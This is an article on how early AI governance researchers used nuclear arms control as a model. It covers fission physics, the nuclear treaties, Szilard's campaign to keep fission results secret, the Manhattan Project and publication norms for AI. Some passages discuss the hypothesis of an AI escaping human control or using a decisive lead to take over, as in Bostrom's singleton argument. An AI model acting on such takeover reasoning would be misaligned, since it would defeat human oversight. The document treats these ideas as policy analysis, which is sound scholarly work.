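# Nuclear arms control as a model in early AI governance research

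## Nuclear arms control and the AI scholars who studied it

Nuclear arms control is the body of treaties, institutions and informal restraints through which states have limited the making, spread, testing and use of nuclear weapons since 1945. From about 2009, a small number of researchers began to study its history with artificial intelligence in mind. They thought AI might become powerful enough to upset the balance between states or escape human control altogether, and the atomic bomb was the obvious earlier case of a science that had become a general danger within a few years. Their papers belong to early AI governance research, the work from before 2023 on how states and institutions might control powerful AI. Several of the main nuclear case studies came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford.

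Much of what the AI scholars debated depends on a few facts of physics, above all how hard it is to get the material for a nuclear bomb.

### Fission and fissile material

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus. Each split releases very little energy by everyday standards, but it also releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one new fission on average, runs steadily at exactly one, as in a power station, and grows exponentially above one. If every fission causes two more, about eighty doublings will split some 2.4 × 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly a kilogram of uranium, in about a millionth of a second. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a useful explosion is more than twenty orders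 of magnitude larger than a single fission.

Ordinary uranium will not explode like this. It is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that are chemically alike but have nuclei of different weights. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons or slows them down. Reactors can work with slow neutrons, which split uranium-235 very efficiently. But as Ord explains, a bomb that relied on them would heat up, push its own atoms apart before the reaction had got far, and fizzle. A bomb needs fast neutrons, which can sustain a chain reaction only when the share of uranium-235 is far higher than in natural uranium. The higher that share is, the less metal the bomb needs.

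Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than one per cent. Enrichment took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Each American uranium bomb required about ten tonnes of natural uranium, which contain about seventy kilograms of uranium-235.

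The second route to a bomb uses plutonium. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron inside a reactor, it turns into neptunium and then into plutonium-239, which splits much as uranium-235 does. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the surrounding uranium, but the weapon is harder to design. A uranium bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of metal into another, each too small to sustain a chain reaction alone. A plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes the metal evenly from all sides. This was the hardest design problem the Americans faced. They pursued both routes at once and finished the first bomb of each kind within three days of each other, although the uranium route cost about three times as much.

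Fissile material is the common name for uranium-235 or plutonium-239 in a form that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. A state cannot build a nuclear bomb without it, however much its physicists know.

### From the discovery of fission to the treaties

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn discovers fission in uranium in Germany. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch work out the basic theory within weeks. |
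| October 1941 | President Roosevelt approves the programme that becomes the Manhattan Project. |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb. |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |
| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority, to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). |
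| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb and ends the American monopoly. Britain follows in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. |
| 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes into being, to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that it stays peaceful. |
| 1968 | States sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of them forgo nuclear weapons and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. |
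| 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limits defences against missiles, so that neither side can hope to strike first and escape retaliation. |

The Baruch Plan was the best known of several schemes for "international control", the 1940s term for governing atomic energy by treaty or through an international body. Older agreements, such as the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, dealt with what armies could do in war. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), attempts to regulate how a technology spreads in peacetime as well began in 1945.

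States never established full international control of nuclear weapons. They later agreed on piecemeal limits, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) sorts into three types. The NPT and five treaties creating regional nuclear-weapon-free zones restrict who may have nuclear weapons. Agreements between Washington and Moscow, such as the early ABM Treaty, restrict what the two largest nuclear powers may deploy. Test bans restrict nuclear explosions. Several of these agreements have ended or never taken effect. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. In *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, Glaser (2022) dates the treaty on intermediate-range missiles from 1988 to 2019 and New START, which capped deployed strategic weapons, from 2011 to 2026. The comprehensive test ban of 1996 has never entered into force.

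Even a record this patchy is unusual. In a 2022 study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre and Lamberth describe arms control as the exception among states, which usually compete in military technology without formal or tacit restraint. They also observe that trust is lowest when agreement is most needed.

### The first comparisons with AI

The earliest papers to compare AI with nuclear weapons did so largely to identify how the two differ. Carl Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, addressed a debate about whether governments could slow AI development. Some writers wanted regulation to allow more time to make AI safe. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, and sometimes cited the failures of nuclear nonproliferation efforts. Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI,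 asked how controlling AI would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. The "intelligence explosion" of the title is a hypothetical event in which AI systems become able to design their own successors, and humans can no longer supervise their progress.

Shulman and Stuart Armstrong (2011) then argued that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to do. They expected a greater gain because they saw AI as the larger threat. One more nuclear state does not overwhelm the others, because deterrence is stable enough and existing powers protect enough of their allies. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests three to eight years apart, and the world survived those gaps. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might amount to many generations of technology, enough for the leader to disarm its nuclear rivals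 safely. AI might also cause a catastrophe during development, before anyone chose to use it. The nearest nuclear parallel is the worry that a test would ignite the atmosphere, but Manhattan Project scientists examined that risk and judged it extremely improbable, so the episode offers little evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a global disaster.

Shulman and Armstrong argued that compliance would be harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable plants, whereas they thought AI research needs skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines across the whole territory of every member state. Punishment might also come too late, because a state that had secretly gone through an intelligence explosion could withstand any sanctions. They thought early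 AI systems might ease the problem if they gave some powers a decisive lead and those powers used it to enforce safety rules. They also outlined a mathematical model of a race, in which the risk of accident depends on the number of competitors, the randomness of development times, the rate at which speed trades against safety, and how much each competitor wants to be the first to build safe AI. All of this assumes that an intelligence explosion would be fast. If progress were gradual, the contrast with nuclear weapons would be much weaker.

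The law professor John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, agreed about the difficulty but drew the opposite conclusion. He was responding to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called for "relinquishment", the abandonment of technologies that might lead to human-level AI. McGinnis argued that a global agreement to do this would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament. Iran and North Korea showed how hard it was to dissuade a determined state from building nuclear weapons, and in his view international institutions could not verify a ban even on those. An AI ban would be harder still, since there were many routes to AI and a researcher could work in a garage. The point about garages is dated, because the most capable models now train on chips that fill whole data centres, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it. McGinnis wanted the United States to keep its military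 lead and to fund research into "friendly" AI that would not harm people, through grants like those the National Institutes of Health give in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026) is a recent defence of the position. McGinnis and Shulman disagreed mainly about whether the danger was large enough to make states accept very intrusive inspection, and hardly at all about verification itself. McGinnis thought the fear of uncontrollable AI was overblown, so he had no reason to expect that states would accept it.

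Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (December 2013), was more hopeful about the value of studying cooperation than about its prospects. Tomasik thought governments had a fair chance of building general AI first, and that hostility between them would tempt each to skimp on safety. He thought the Cold War and the campaigns against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could partly inform efforts to avert such a race, but suspected that robots and nanotechnology might be better analogues than nuclear weapons because states can build them more secretly. He quoted McGinnis's doubts and cited Ted Greenwood's 1986 finding that no arms control agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted at the time and was able to build. He also worried that talk of an AI arms race might help start one, but tentatively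 concluded that this risk was small.

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought these concerns to a wide public. Its publisher's summary uses a nuclear image, describing the problem as how to achieve a "controlled detonation" of machine intelligence. The book uses nuclear history to examine a narrower problem, whether the leader in a powerful technology would use its lead to take control of the world. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and it might have used that lead to make itself the unchallengeable centre of a world government, which Bostrom calls a singleton. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article drawn from the relevant chapter, gives three reasons it did not: states fear losing what they have more than they want what others have, factions within them have conflicting aims, and a first strike on Soviet cities would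 have done enormous human and moral harm. Bostrom used the American monopoly as a contrast, because an AI system with a comparable lead might have none of these reasons for restraint.

### The case studies

All these writers treated the nuclear record more or less as common knowledge, but Katja Grace set out to check a piece of it. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived the neutron chain reaction in 1933, was reputed to have foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and acted successfully to reduce the risk. *New report* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) announced Grace's 72-page study, gives the study's purpose as finding out whether that story is true and whether it holds lessons for AI. Grace used primary and secondary sources and interviews. In April 2014, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked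 Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how Szilard could have intended a patent to help, since patents normally make ideas public. The study was part of a wider search for people who had acted early on a predicted danger, and the research project AI Impacts lists the Szilard patent among its candidate cases.

Remco Zwetsloot's (2018) reading list for newcomers to AI and international security has a separate section on the history of arms control. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, Matthijs Maas (2019) asked whether states could prevent, channel or contain the military use of AI, a more immediate concern than superintelligence. Maas examined nuclear weapons using three concepts. The first was the growth of norms against a weapon. The second was the "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a diagnosis of a problem and bring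 it into policy. The third was the "normal accident", a failure that no operator can rule out because the system is too complex and its parts too tightly connected.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is the fullest study of the attempts at international control of nuclear weapons. Waqar Zaidi had already published on earlier proposals for the international control of aviation, and Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who founded GovAI. They concentrated on the years 1943 to 1951 and asked whether statesmen will set narrow interests aside when they face a technology that could destroy everyone. The paper follows the negotiations mainly from the American side, because historians have written much less about Soviet policy.

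Three further inquiries date from 2022. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) asked whether the leader in an AI race could strike a deal with a laggard similar to the NPT, which offered civilian technology in return for a promise not to seek the bomb. The leader would share some discoveries, and the laggard would stay out of the most dangerous research. They answered with a formal model in which two rivals accumulate knowledge over time, each new technology may harm both, and whoever first reaches "transformative" AI wins a large prize. A case study of the NPT follows. Another inquiry raised the awkward question of whether the Americans had been racing anybody in the Manhattan Project, given that Germany had decided against a full-scale programme in 1942. In November, Ord published a study of how the bomb came to exist. It breaks the work into prerequisites, from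 the idea of fission to the purchase of graphite, grades each by difficulty, and records which countries failed at which.

### Why they chose the bomb

Other technologies were available. Zaidi and Dafoe mention aviation, chemical and biological weapons, telecommunications and the internet, all of which had prompted schemes for international governance, and they rate aviation the next best parallel. They give five reasons for preferring the nuclear case:

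1. **Recognised power.** Governments knew from the moment the bomb became public that it was important, and made policy accordingly.
2. **Uncertainty.** The bomb arrived suddenly and few people understood it, so officials and the public argued at length about what it would do, including about its ethics.
3. **Perceived existential risk.** Many people, among them scientists and officials with influence, believed it could end civilisation, and that belief drove the debate on international control.
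4. **Rivalry.** States competed, negotiated and raced one another from early on.
5. **Fast-moving science.** The technology rested on complex research that was still developing quickly.

Four of these five describe how people and governments behaved, and only the last describes the technology. The list doesn't include any claim that AI is a weapon or has an ingredient like uranium, and Zaidi and Dafoe follow it with a longer list of differences, beginning with the role of private companies. They were drawn to the politics of the period. For a short time, great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people in the only country that had it considered giving it up. Many other works also look to nuclear history for lessons on governing AI, and Hatz (2025) reviews 43 of them in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

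Ord had different reasons for choosing the bomb as a case. Historians have studied it in great detail, and its makers knew from the start how much it would matter, so researchers can see how they planned. Ord also saw it as something of a natural experiment, since the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all tried to build one during the Second World War, and comparing their attempts shows which obstacles were really hard. Five attempts are more informative than one, but these were far from independent. They all began from the same published physics, Britain merged its programme into the American one, and the Soviet Union had spies in both.

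## Leo Szilard's secrecy campaign, 1933–1940

Leo Szilard tried for most of a decade to keep the dangerous parts of nuclear physics out of print. For nearly all of that time he had no government support and could only try to persuade his colleagues, so his campaign is a test of whether scientists can withhold a discovery by agreement among themselves.

### The secret patent

In 1933 Szilard, who had recently fled Germany for England, realised that a neutron could start a chain reaction if it struck a nucleus that then released two neutrons. Nobody knew of a nucleus that did this, but in 1934 he applied for a British patent on the idea. He warned officials that it might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs and asked them to keep the patent secret, which British law allowed for weapons.

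Historians disagree about what Szilard wanted from the patent. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews, describes a patent as the only way a scientist could then control the use of his work. Alex Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard mainly wanted attention, since a secret filing would force military and technical officials to examine the idea closely, and they might then pay for research. They did not, and Wellerstein thinks they had good reason, because the application depended on a process that no experiment had shown and mixed one good idea with several wrong ones. Szilard came to doubt it too. According to the editors' notes to his "Reminiscences" in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to the Admiralty in December 1938 to withdraw the patent, and cabled five weeks later to reinstate it, having heard about fission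 in the meantime.

In 1935 Szilard also proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results with each other but not publish them. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and secret science was foreign to them.

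### The appeals to Fermi and Joliot-Curie

Szilard was in Princeton in January 1939 when he heard about fission. He realized that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus would probably release neutrons, and he wanted to speak at once to the two people he thought most likely to realize the same thing: Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. But he came down with a fever and spent a week or more in bed. By the time he recovered, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction and talked about it at a private meeting in Washington.

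Szilard's cold probably made little difference. Ord finds that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of hearing about fission. In the previous six years, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it. Once fission was public, the chain reaction was an easy next idea, and an agreement among a few friends could not have contained it.

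Fermi answered the request for secrecy with "Nuts!" He explained that he saw only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it may kill you. Szilard writes in the "Reminiscences" that he and Fermi disagreed about what caution required. Fermi thought it meant playing down an unlikely danger, and Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real until experiments ruled it out.

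On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might need to stop publishing on fission, and that he would cable if they agreed. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, about his own work on fission, and did not mention secrecy. The French now knew that they had a competitor and had no sign that he would hold back his results. No cable came, and on 18 March *Nature* printed their finding that fission releases neutrons.

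The Columbia physicists had also found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn used it to detect the neutrons. Fermi's group confirmed the result by another method. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to withhold the results. Fermi believed that science depended on publication, but he agreed to go along with the majority and arranged a delay.

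Fermi and Szilard resumed their argument when they heard about the Paris paper. Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the key figure, the number of neutrons each fission releases. He also thought Joliot-Curie would agree to secrecy if Columbia did not publish, because the Americans could read French results but the French could not read American ones. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department.

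While Pegram hesitated, Szilard and his friends worked out a scheme to delay publication. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled the details to Hans Halban, a friend who worked with Joliot-Curie. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but editors would delay printing them. The physicists would also send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. British physicists promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington working on similar experiments agreed to withhold future papers. Szilard and his friends also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper. According to Weart, the scheme needed little more than French consent.

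The French refused. Around 5 April they cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from fission in February. Szilard answered that the report concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron, and that its discoverers had since promised to cooperate. In his final reply, Joliot-Curie said he preferred to publish now.

Weart reconstructs the French team's reasons for refusing Szilard's secrecy pact from their recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were more interested in nuclear power, and were more likely to get the money they needed for it if they published first. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come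 from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries could be kept from the Germans and Soviets.

Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too, partly because Rabi had mistakenly concluded that its results were already widely known. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about them, but that physicist had heard from Szilard, who had sworn him to secrecy.

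On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about two and a half, but either is enough for a chain reaction. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and a secret project began in the War Office immediately afterwards.

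### Graphite, plutonium and American censorship

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its physicists kept publishing. Szilard raised the matter with the new uranium committee, which Roosevelt had set up after receiving a letter from Einstein. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet made their names and would lose the most. The committee did nothing about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings told the physicists that they could censor themselves.

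Szilard had already begun with his own paper. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations for a uranium-graphite reactor and asked Tate not to print them yet. According to the "Reminiscences", he also told Einstein that he would publish the paper unless the government asked him not to and began to take the subject seriously. This was partly a bluff, since he had already asked for the delay.

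Graphite mattered because a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found that it was very low. Szilard suggested keeping the value secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side this time, and Fermi complied. Later that year German physicists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure. They gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

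In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would make plutonium, which had not yet been discovered. The paper in effect described the easier route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication, partly by implying that an official policy of withholding papers was coming. Two weeks later, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with bombs published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, in the *Physical Review*.

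Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who knew Szilard well and had just become chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium publications. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would pass the harmless ones and show the others only to a few researchers. Journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates and a note on their authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission. When Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley later submitted letters on plutonium, the journal held them until 1946. In *Secrets*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Jeremy Bernstein quotes the accompanying note, which explains that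 the delay was voluntary.

Wellerstein regards this system as Szilard's most important legacy from the period. Individuals ran it at first, followed by the journals, then civilian officials, and by 1943 the army. Its creators expected it to be temporary. It also caused trouble early on for Szilard, who had started it. In the spring of 1940, the chairman of the uranium committee wanted to exclude him and Fermi from a meeting on the grounds that the subject was secret.

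### How much the secrecy achieved

Wellerstein was one of two people interviewed for Grace's study, whose conclusions MIRI published with a warning that nobody had independently vetted them. Grace credits Szilard with several correct predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that the resulting bombs could matter in the war with Germany. Szilard's patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. The effort to withhold papers was more successful, keeping many sensitive results out of print and encouraging others to be secretive. But it largely ended when Joliot-Curie refused to join, and Joliot-Curie's paper led several powers to start nuclear programmes. On balance, Szilard probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

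The claim that one refusal largely ended Szilard's effort is right for 1939 but not for 1940, when American physicists withheld their most useful papers. It is harder to say how much those papers would have helped anyone. The table draws on Weart and Ord.

| Result | Published or withheld | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per fission (Paris, April 1939) | Published | Scientists alerted the British and German governments. |
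| Calculations for a uranium–graphite reactor (Szilard, February 1940) | Withheld | Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator until 1943. German physicists mostly used layers until February 1945. |
| Low neutron absorption of carbon (Columbia, spring 1940) | Withheld | German and British physicists got it wrong. Soviet physicists got it right and published in 1940. |
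| Plutonium as bomb material (Turner, May 1940) | Withheld | German physicists had the idea by July 1940 and British physicists by early 1941. Soviet physicists learned of it through spies in 1943. |
| Discovery of neptunium (Berkeley, June 1940) | Published | Soviet physicists found the paper useful, but only three years later. |

Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's carbon value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That assumes German physicists would have noticed the number and trusted it over their own. But the Soviet result appeared in the *Physical Review*, the most obvious place to look, and Ord finds no sign that the countries that needed it noticed. A paper by Fermi, a Nobel laureate, might have had more effect. Withholding Turner's paper can have delayed Germany by only a few weeks, because physicists there had the same idea by July.

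Szilard's own paper may have been the most valuable of the five. By the summer of 1939 he had worked out that a reactor runs best with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator in a lattice. German and Soviet physicists took years to reach the same conclusion. If the paper made the lattice's advantage clear, and if they had read it, it could have corrected a mistake that held both programmes back.

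Joliot-Curie's refusal is also hard to judge because the April paper alarmed both Germany and Britain. Wellerstein credits British scientists with convincing Washington in 1941 that a bomb was practical. If the French had not published the paper, both sides might have started later, and it is unclear whether the Allies would have gained from that.

According to Ord, secrecy also alerted the Soviets, who inferred that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began to disappear from the journals. Ord dates this to 1940, which seems early, since Breit's committee began work only that June, but the mechanism is plausible at any date. Ord also argues that one of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could be built. Governments hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might fail, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as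 the bombing of Hiroshima showed that it was possible.

### Bohr's objection

Fermi and Joliot-Curie had made the discoveries that Szilard wanted to suppress, so they had a personal interest in publishing. Niels Bohr objected on principle. Ord reports that Bohr believed the world's progress required science to be completely open and above national disputes, and that he saw secrecy as a grave threat to this. Bohr also thought a devastating explosion unlikely, and he did not believe that physicists could keep important results from military experts when so much was already public. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery in 1939, supports his view of how much was public, since it reports that people commonly knew a terribly destructive bomb had come closer. Bohr still agreed to cooperate, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with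 him before publishing.

Other scientists opposed secrecy because it shuts out criticism and lets errors survive. The German mistake about graphite, for example, lasted the whole war, and an open exchange with foreign laboratories would probably have exposed it. The Americans made a comparable mistake by not considering a fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British told them that slow neutrons would not work. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz later turned this into an argument about national security. He claimed in a 1989 essay that the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits even in a contest with an adversary. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* discusses his essay.

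Szilard's scheme partly answered this objection, because friendly laboratories would have kept reading and correcting each other's work. It did not answer Bohr, who opposed any division of science between friends and enemies. But the war had already divided science by the autumn of 1939, and American openness would have been almost entirely one-sided.

### Publication norms in AI

AI researchers had a similar argument in 2019, with almost no reference to Szilard. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it released the model in stages, holding back the weights of the larger versions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version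 to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that holding back was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, found that both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw, wait for a repair, and then publish. This works because repairs are cheap, quick and easy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the same was true of AI, because attacks that use it often exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch cannot stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

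Their nuclear example was uranium enrichment in the 1960s. A centrifuge blueprint would have helped India or Pakistan build a bomb but not a better shelter. They concluded that in a significant fraction of AI cases, publication would harm security more than it helped, though they did not count the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress.

Their framework also explains much of what happened to Szilard. They argue that publication helps a reader most when the reader can use a result but could not have found it alone. The idea of a chain reaction did not meet the second condition once fission was known, because any good nuclear physicist could think of it. The carbon value came closer to meeting both conditions, since German physicists tried to find it and failed.

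Shevlane and Dafoe also reject one of Joliot-Curie's reasons for publishing, that others would do so anyway. They say researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to decide. This is an attractive ethical principle, but it would not have reassured the French, who could not know whether the rest of the field would follow it.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes the general form of the French problem, although it does not mention Szilard either. Bostrom was less worried about misuse than about a close race, in which a leading developer could not pause for safety work without losing its lead. He argues that if enough teams are near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. The same arithmetic applies to publication. If each of *n* teams would independently publish a dangerous result with probability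 *p*, the chance that all stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, five teams keep the secret 77% of the time and fifty teams only 8%.

Szilard's agreement collapsed in the spring of 1939, when only two groups were doing the crucial experiment, yet Breit's held a year later with many more laboratories involved. By then France was falling and few American physicists still thought secrecy absurd. Foreign rivals had mostly stopped publishing, so an American who kept quiet was less likely to lose credit to them. Breit also had the cooperation of journal editors, so he did not need the consent of every laboratory, as Szilard had, because a dissenter would have to find a journal willing to print the paper.

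A voluntary agreement not to publish can therefore hold despite a dissenter if the dissenter has no easy way to publish or does not have the result. The first condition is mostly absent in AI research, because researchers can post papers and code online without an editor's approval. The Brown students needed nobody's permission. The nearest equivalent to Breit's committee is the management of a large AI company, which can stop its own employees from publishing. Management has strong commercial reasons to do so, but the results it withholds for those reasons will not always be the most dangerous ones.

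When Bostrom wrote, researchers at leading companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, partly because talented people wanted to work where they could build a reputation. Szilard had seen the same problem when he asked for money to compensate young physicists. Bostrom thought developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals, and could perhaps publish early research freely and restrict publication later. An early post from the Future of Life Institute also argued for a compromise, because complete openness and complete secrecy both seemed very bad.

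By late 2026 the leading American AI companies are much less open. They still publish some research, but they keep the weights of their strongest models private and have not released some models at all. Other developers let anyone download their weights. The best of these open models are Chinese and some months behind. Secrecy about weights and methods can still preserve a lead of that size, which would matter if the leader used the time for safety work. But secrecy cannot hide that such a model is possible, the kind of knowledge Ord thought so valuable in the nuclear case, because a company that sells access to a model shows everyone that it works.

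## State monopoly in the bomb and private development of AI

By 1943 the US Army had taken over the secrecy that physicists and journal editors had started voluntarily, and it ran nearly everything else in the bomb project. The federal government paid for the work, owned the main plants and the metal they produced, and decided who could know what. AI development is led by companies, and early AI governance researchers saw this difference as one of the main ways nuclear history could mislead them. How much the history misleads depends on how complete the government's monopoly was, and on how much control a government can get over an industry it does not own.

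### How the government built the bomb

The United States was slow to commit. For most of the first three years, a poorly run committee under Lyman Briggs handled the subject. In July 1941 British scientists finished the MAUD report, which concluded that a uranium bomb was practical, and sent it to Washington. Briggs filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley then pressed the case in Washington. In September 1942 the project got top priority for supplies and a new head, General Leslie Groves. By Ord's count, the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years before that month and about $1.8 billion in the three years after.

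The Manhattan Project cost $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. This equalled only nine days of American war spending and about a third of what the country spent on tanks. In 1944, the peak year, the project took about 0.4% of GDP. (Ord also gives the peak as a two-thousandth of GDP, but his spending figures support the higher number.) In June 1944 some 125,000 people worked on it, almost one in every thousand Americans. Conditions were bad and many people left, so about half a million worked on it at some point.

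Only about 8% of the Manhattan Project's money went on scientific work of any kind. Most of the money went on the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with 20% going to the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington State, and 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Ord distinguishes steps that need "insight" from steps that need "grind", meaning steady progress that money and ordinary labour can buy. The government could buy as much grind as it wanted, but it could not quickly produce more first-rate physicists.

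A private company would have been unlikely to build the bomb. The MAUD report estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times as much. A private investor who trusted the estimate would have run out of money long before the plant was finished, and the government would have been the only possible customer.

Companies still did most of the work. Du Pont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, while Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. The figure of 125,000 covers only contractors' staff, not the several thousand soldiers. The government had a monopoly because it owned what the contractors made and no one else could buy it.

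Groves also controlled what his staff knew. Most workers learned only what their own task required, and many at Oak Ridge didn't know what they had been making until they heard the news about Hiroshima. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a big mistake, because the scientists had done much of the best thinking on the subject and the politicians had spent very little time on it.

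Congress extended the monopoly into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act moved control from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned all fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it, and inventors could not patent atomic weapons. The Act also created a category of information called "restricted data", which covered how to make bombs and fissile material, regardless of who had produced the information. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without seeing any government papers, might therefore possess a state secret. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". The Act also stopped the sharing of nuclear information with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. American companies could not own reactors until 1954, or fissile material until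 1964.

### Soviet espionage and the Smyth Report

Wellerstein argues that security on the Manhattan Project was meant to stop enemies and allies from spying and to keep Congress, the public and most of the staff from learning what was going on. It failed only to stop the allies' spying. Groves worried a good deal that Congress might cut off the money or hold investigations, and he later testified that his security officers had concentrated more on leaks and indiscretions than on disloyalty. The FBI and army intelligence, which did not get on, split the responsibility for catching spies.

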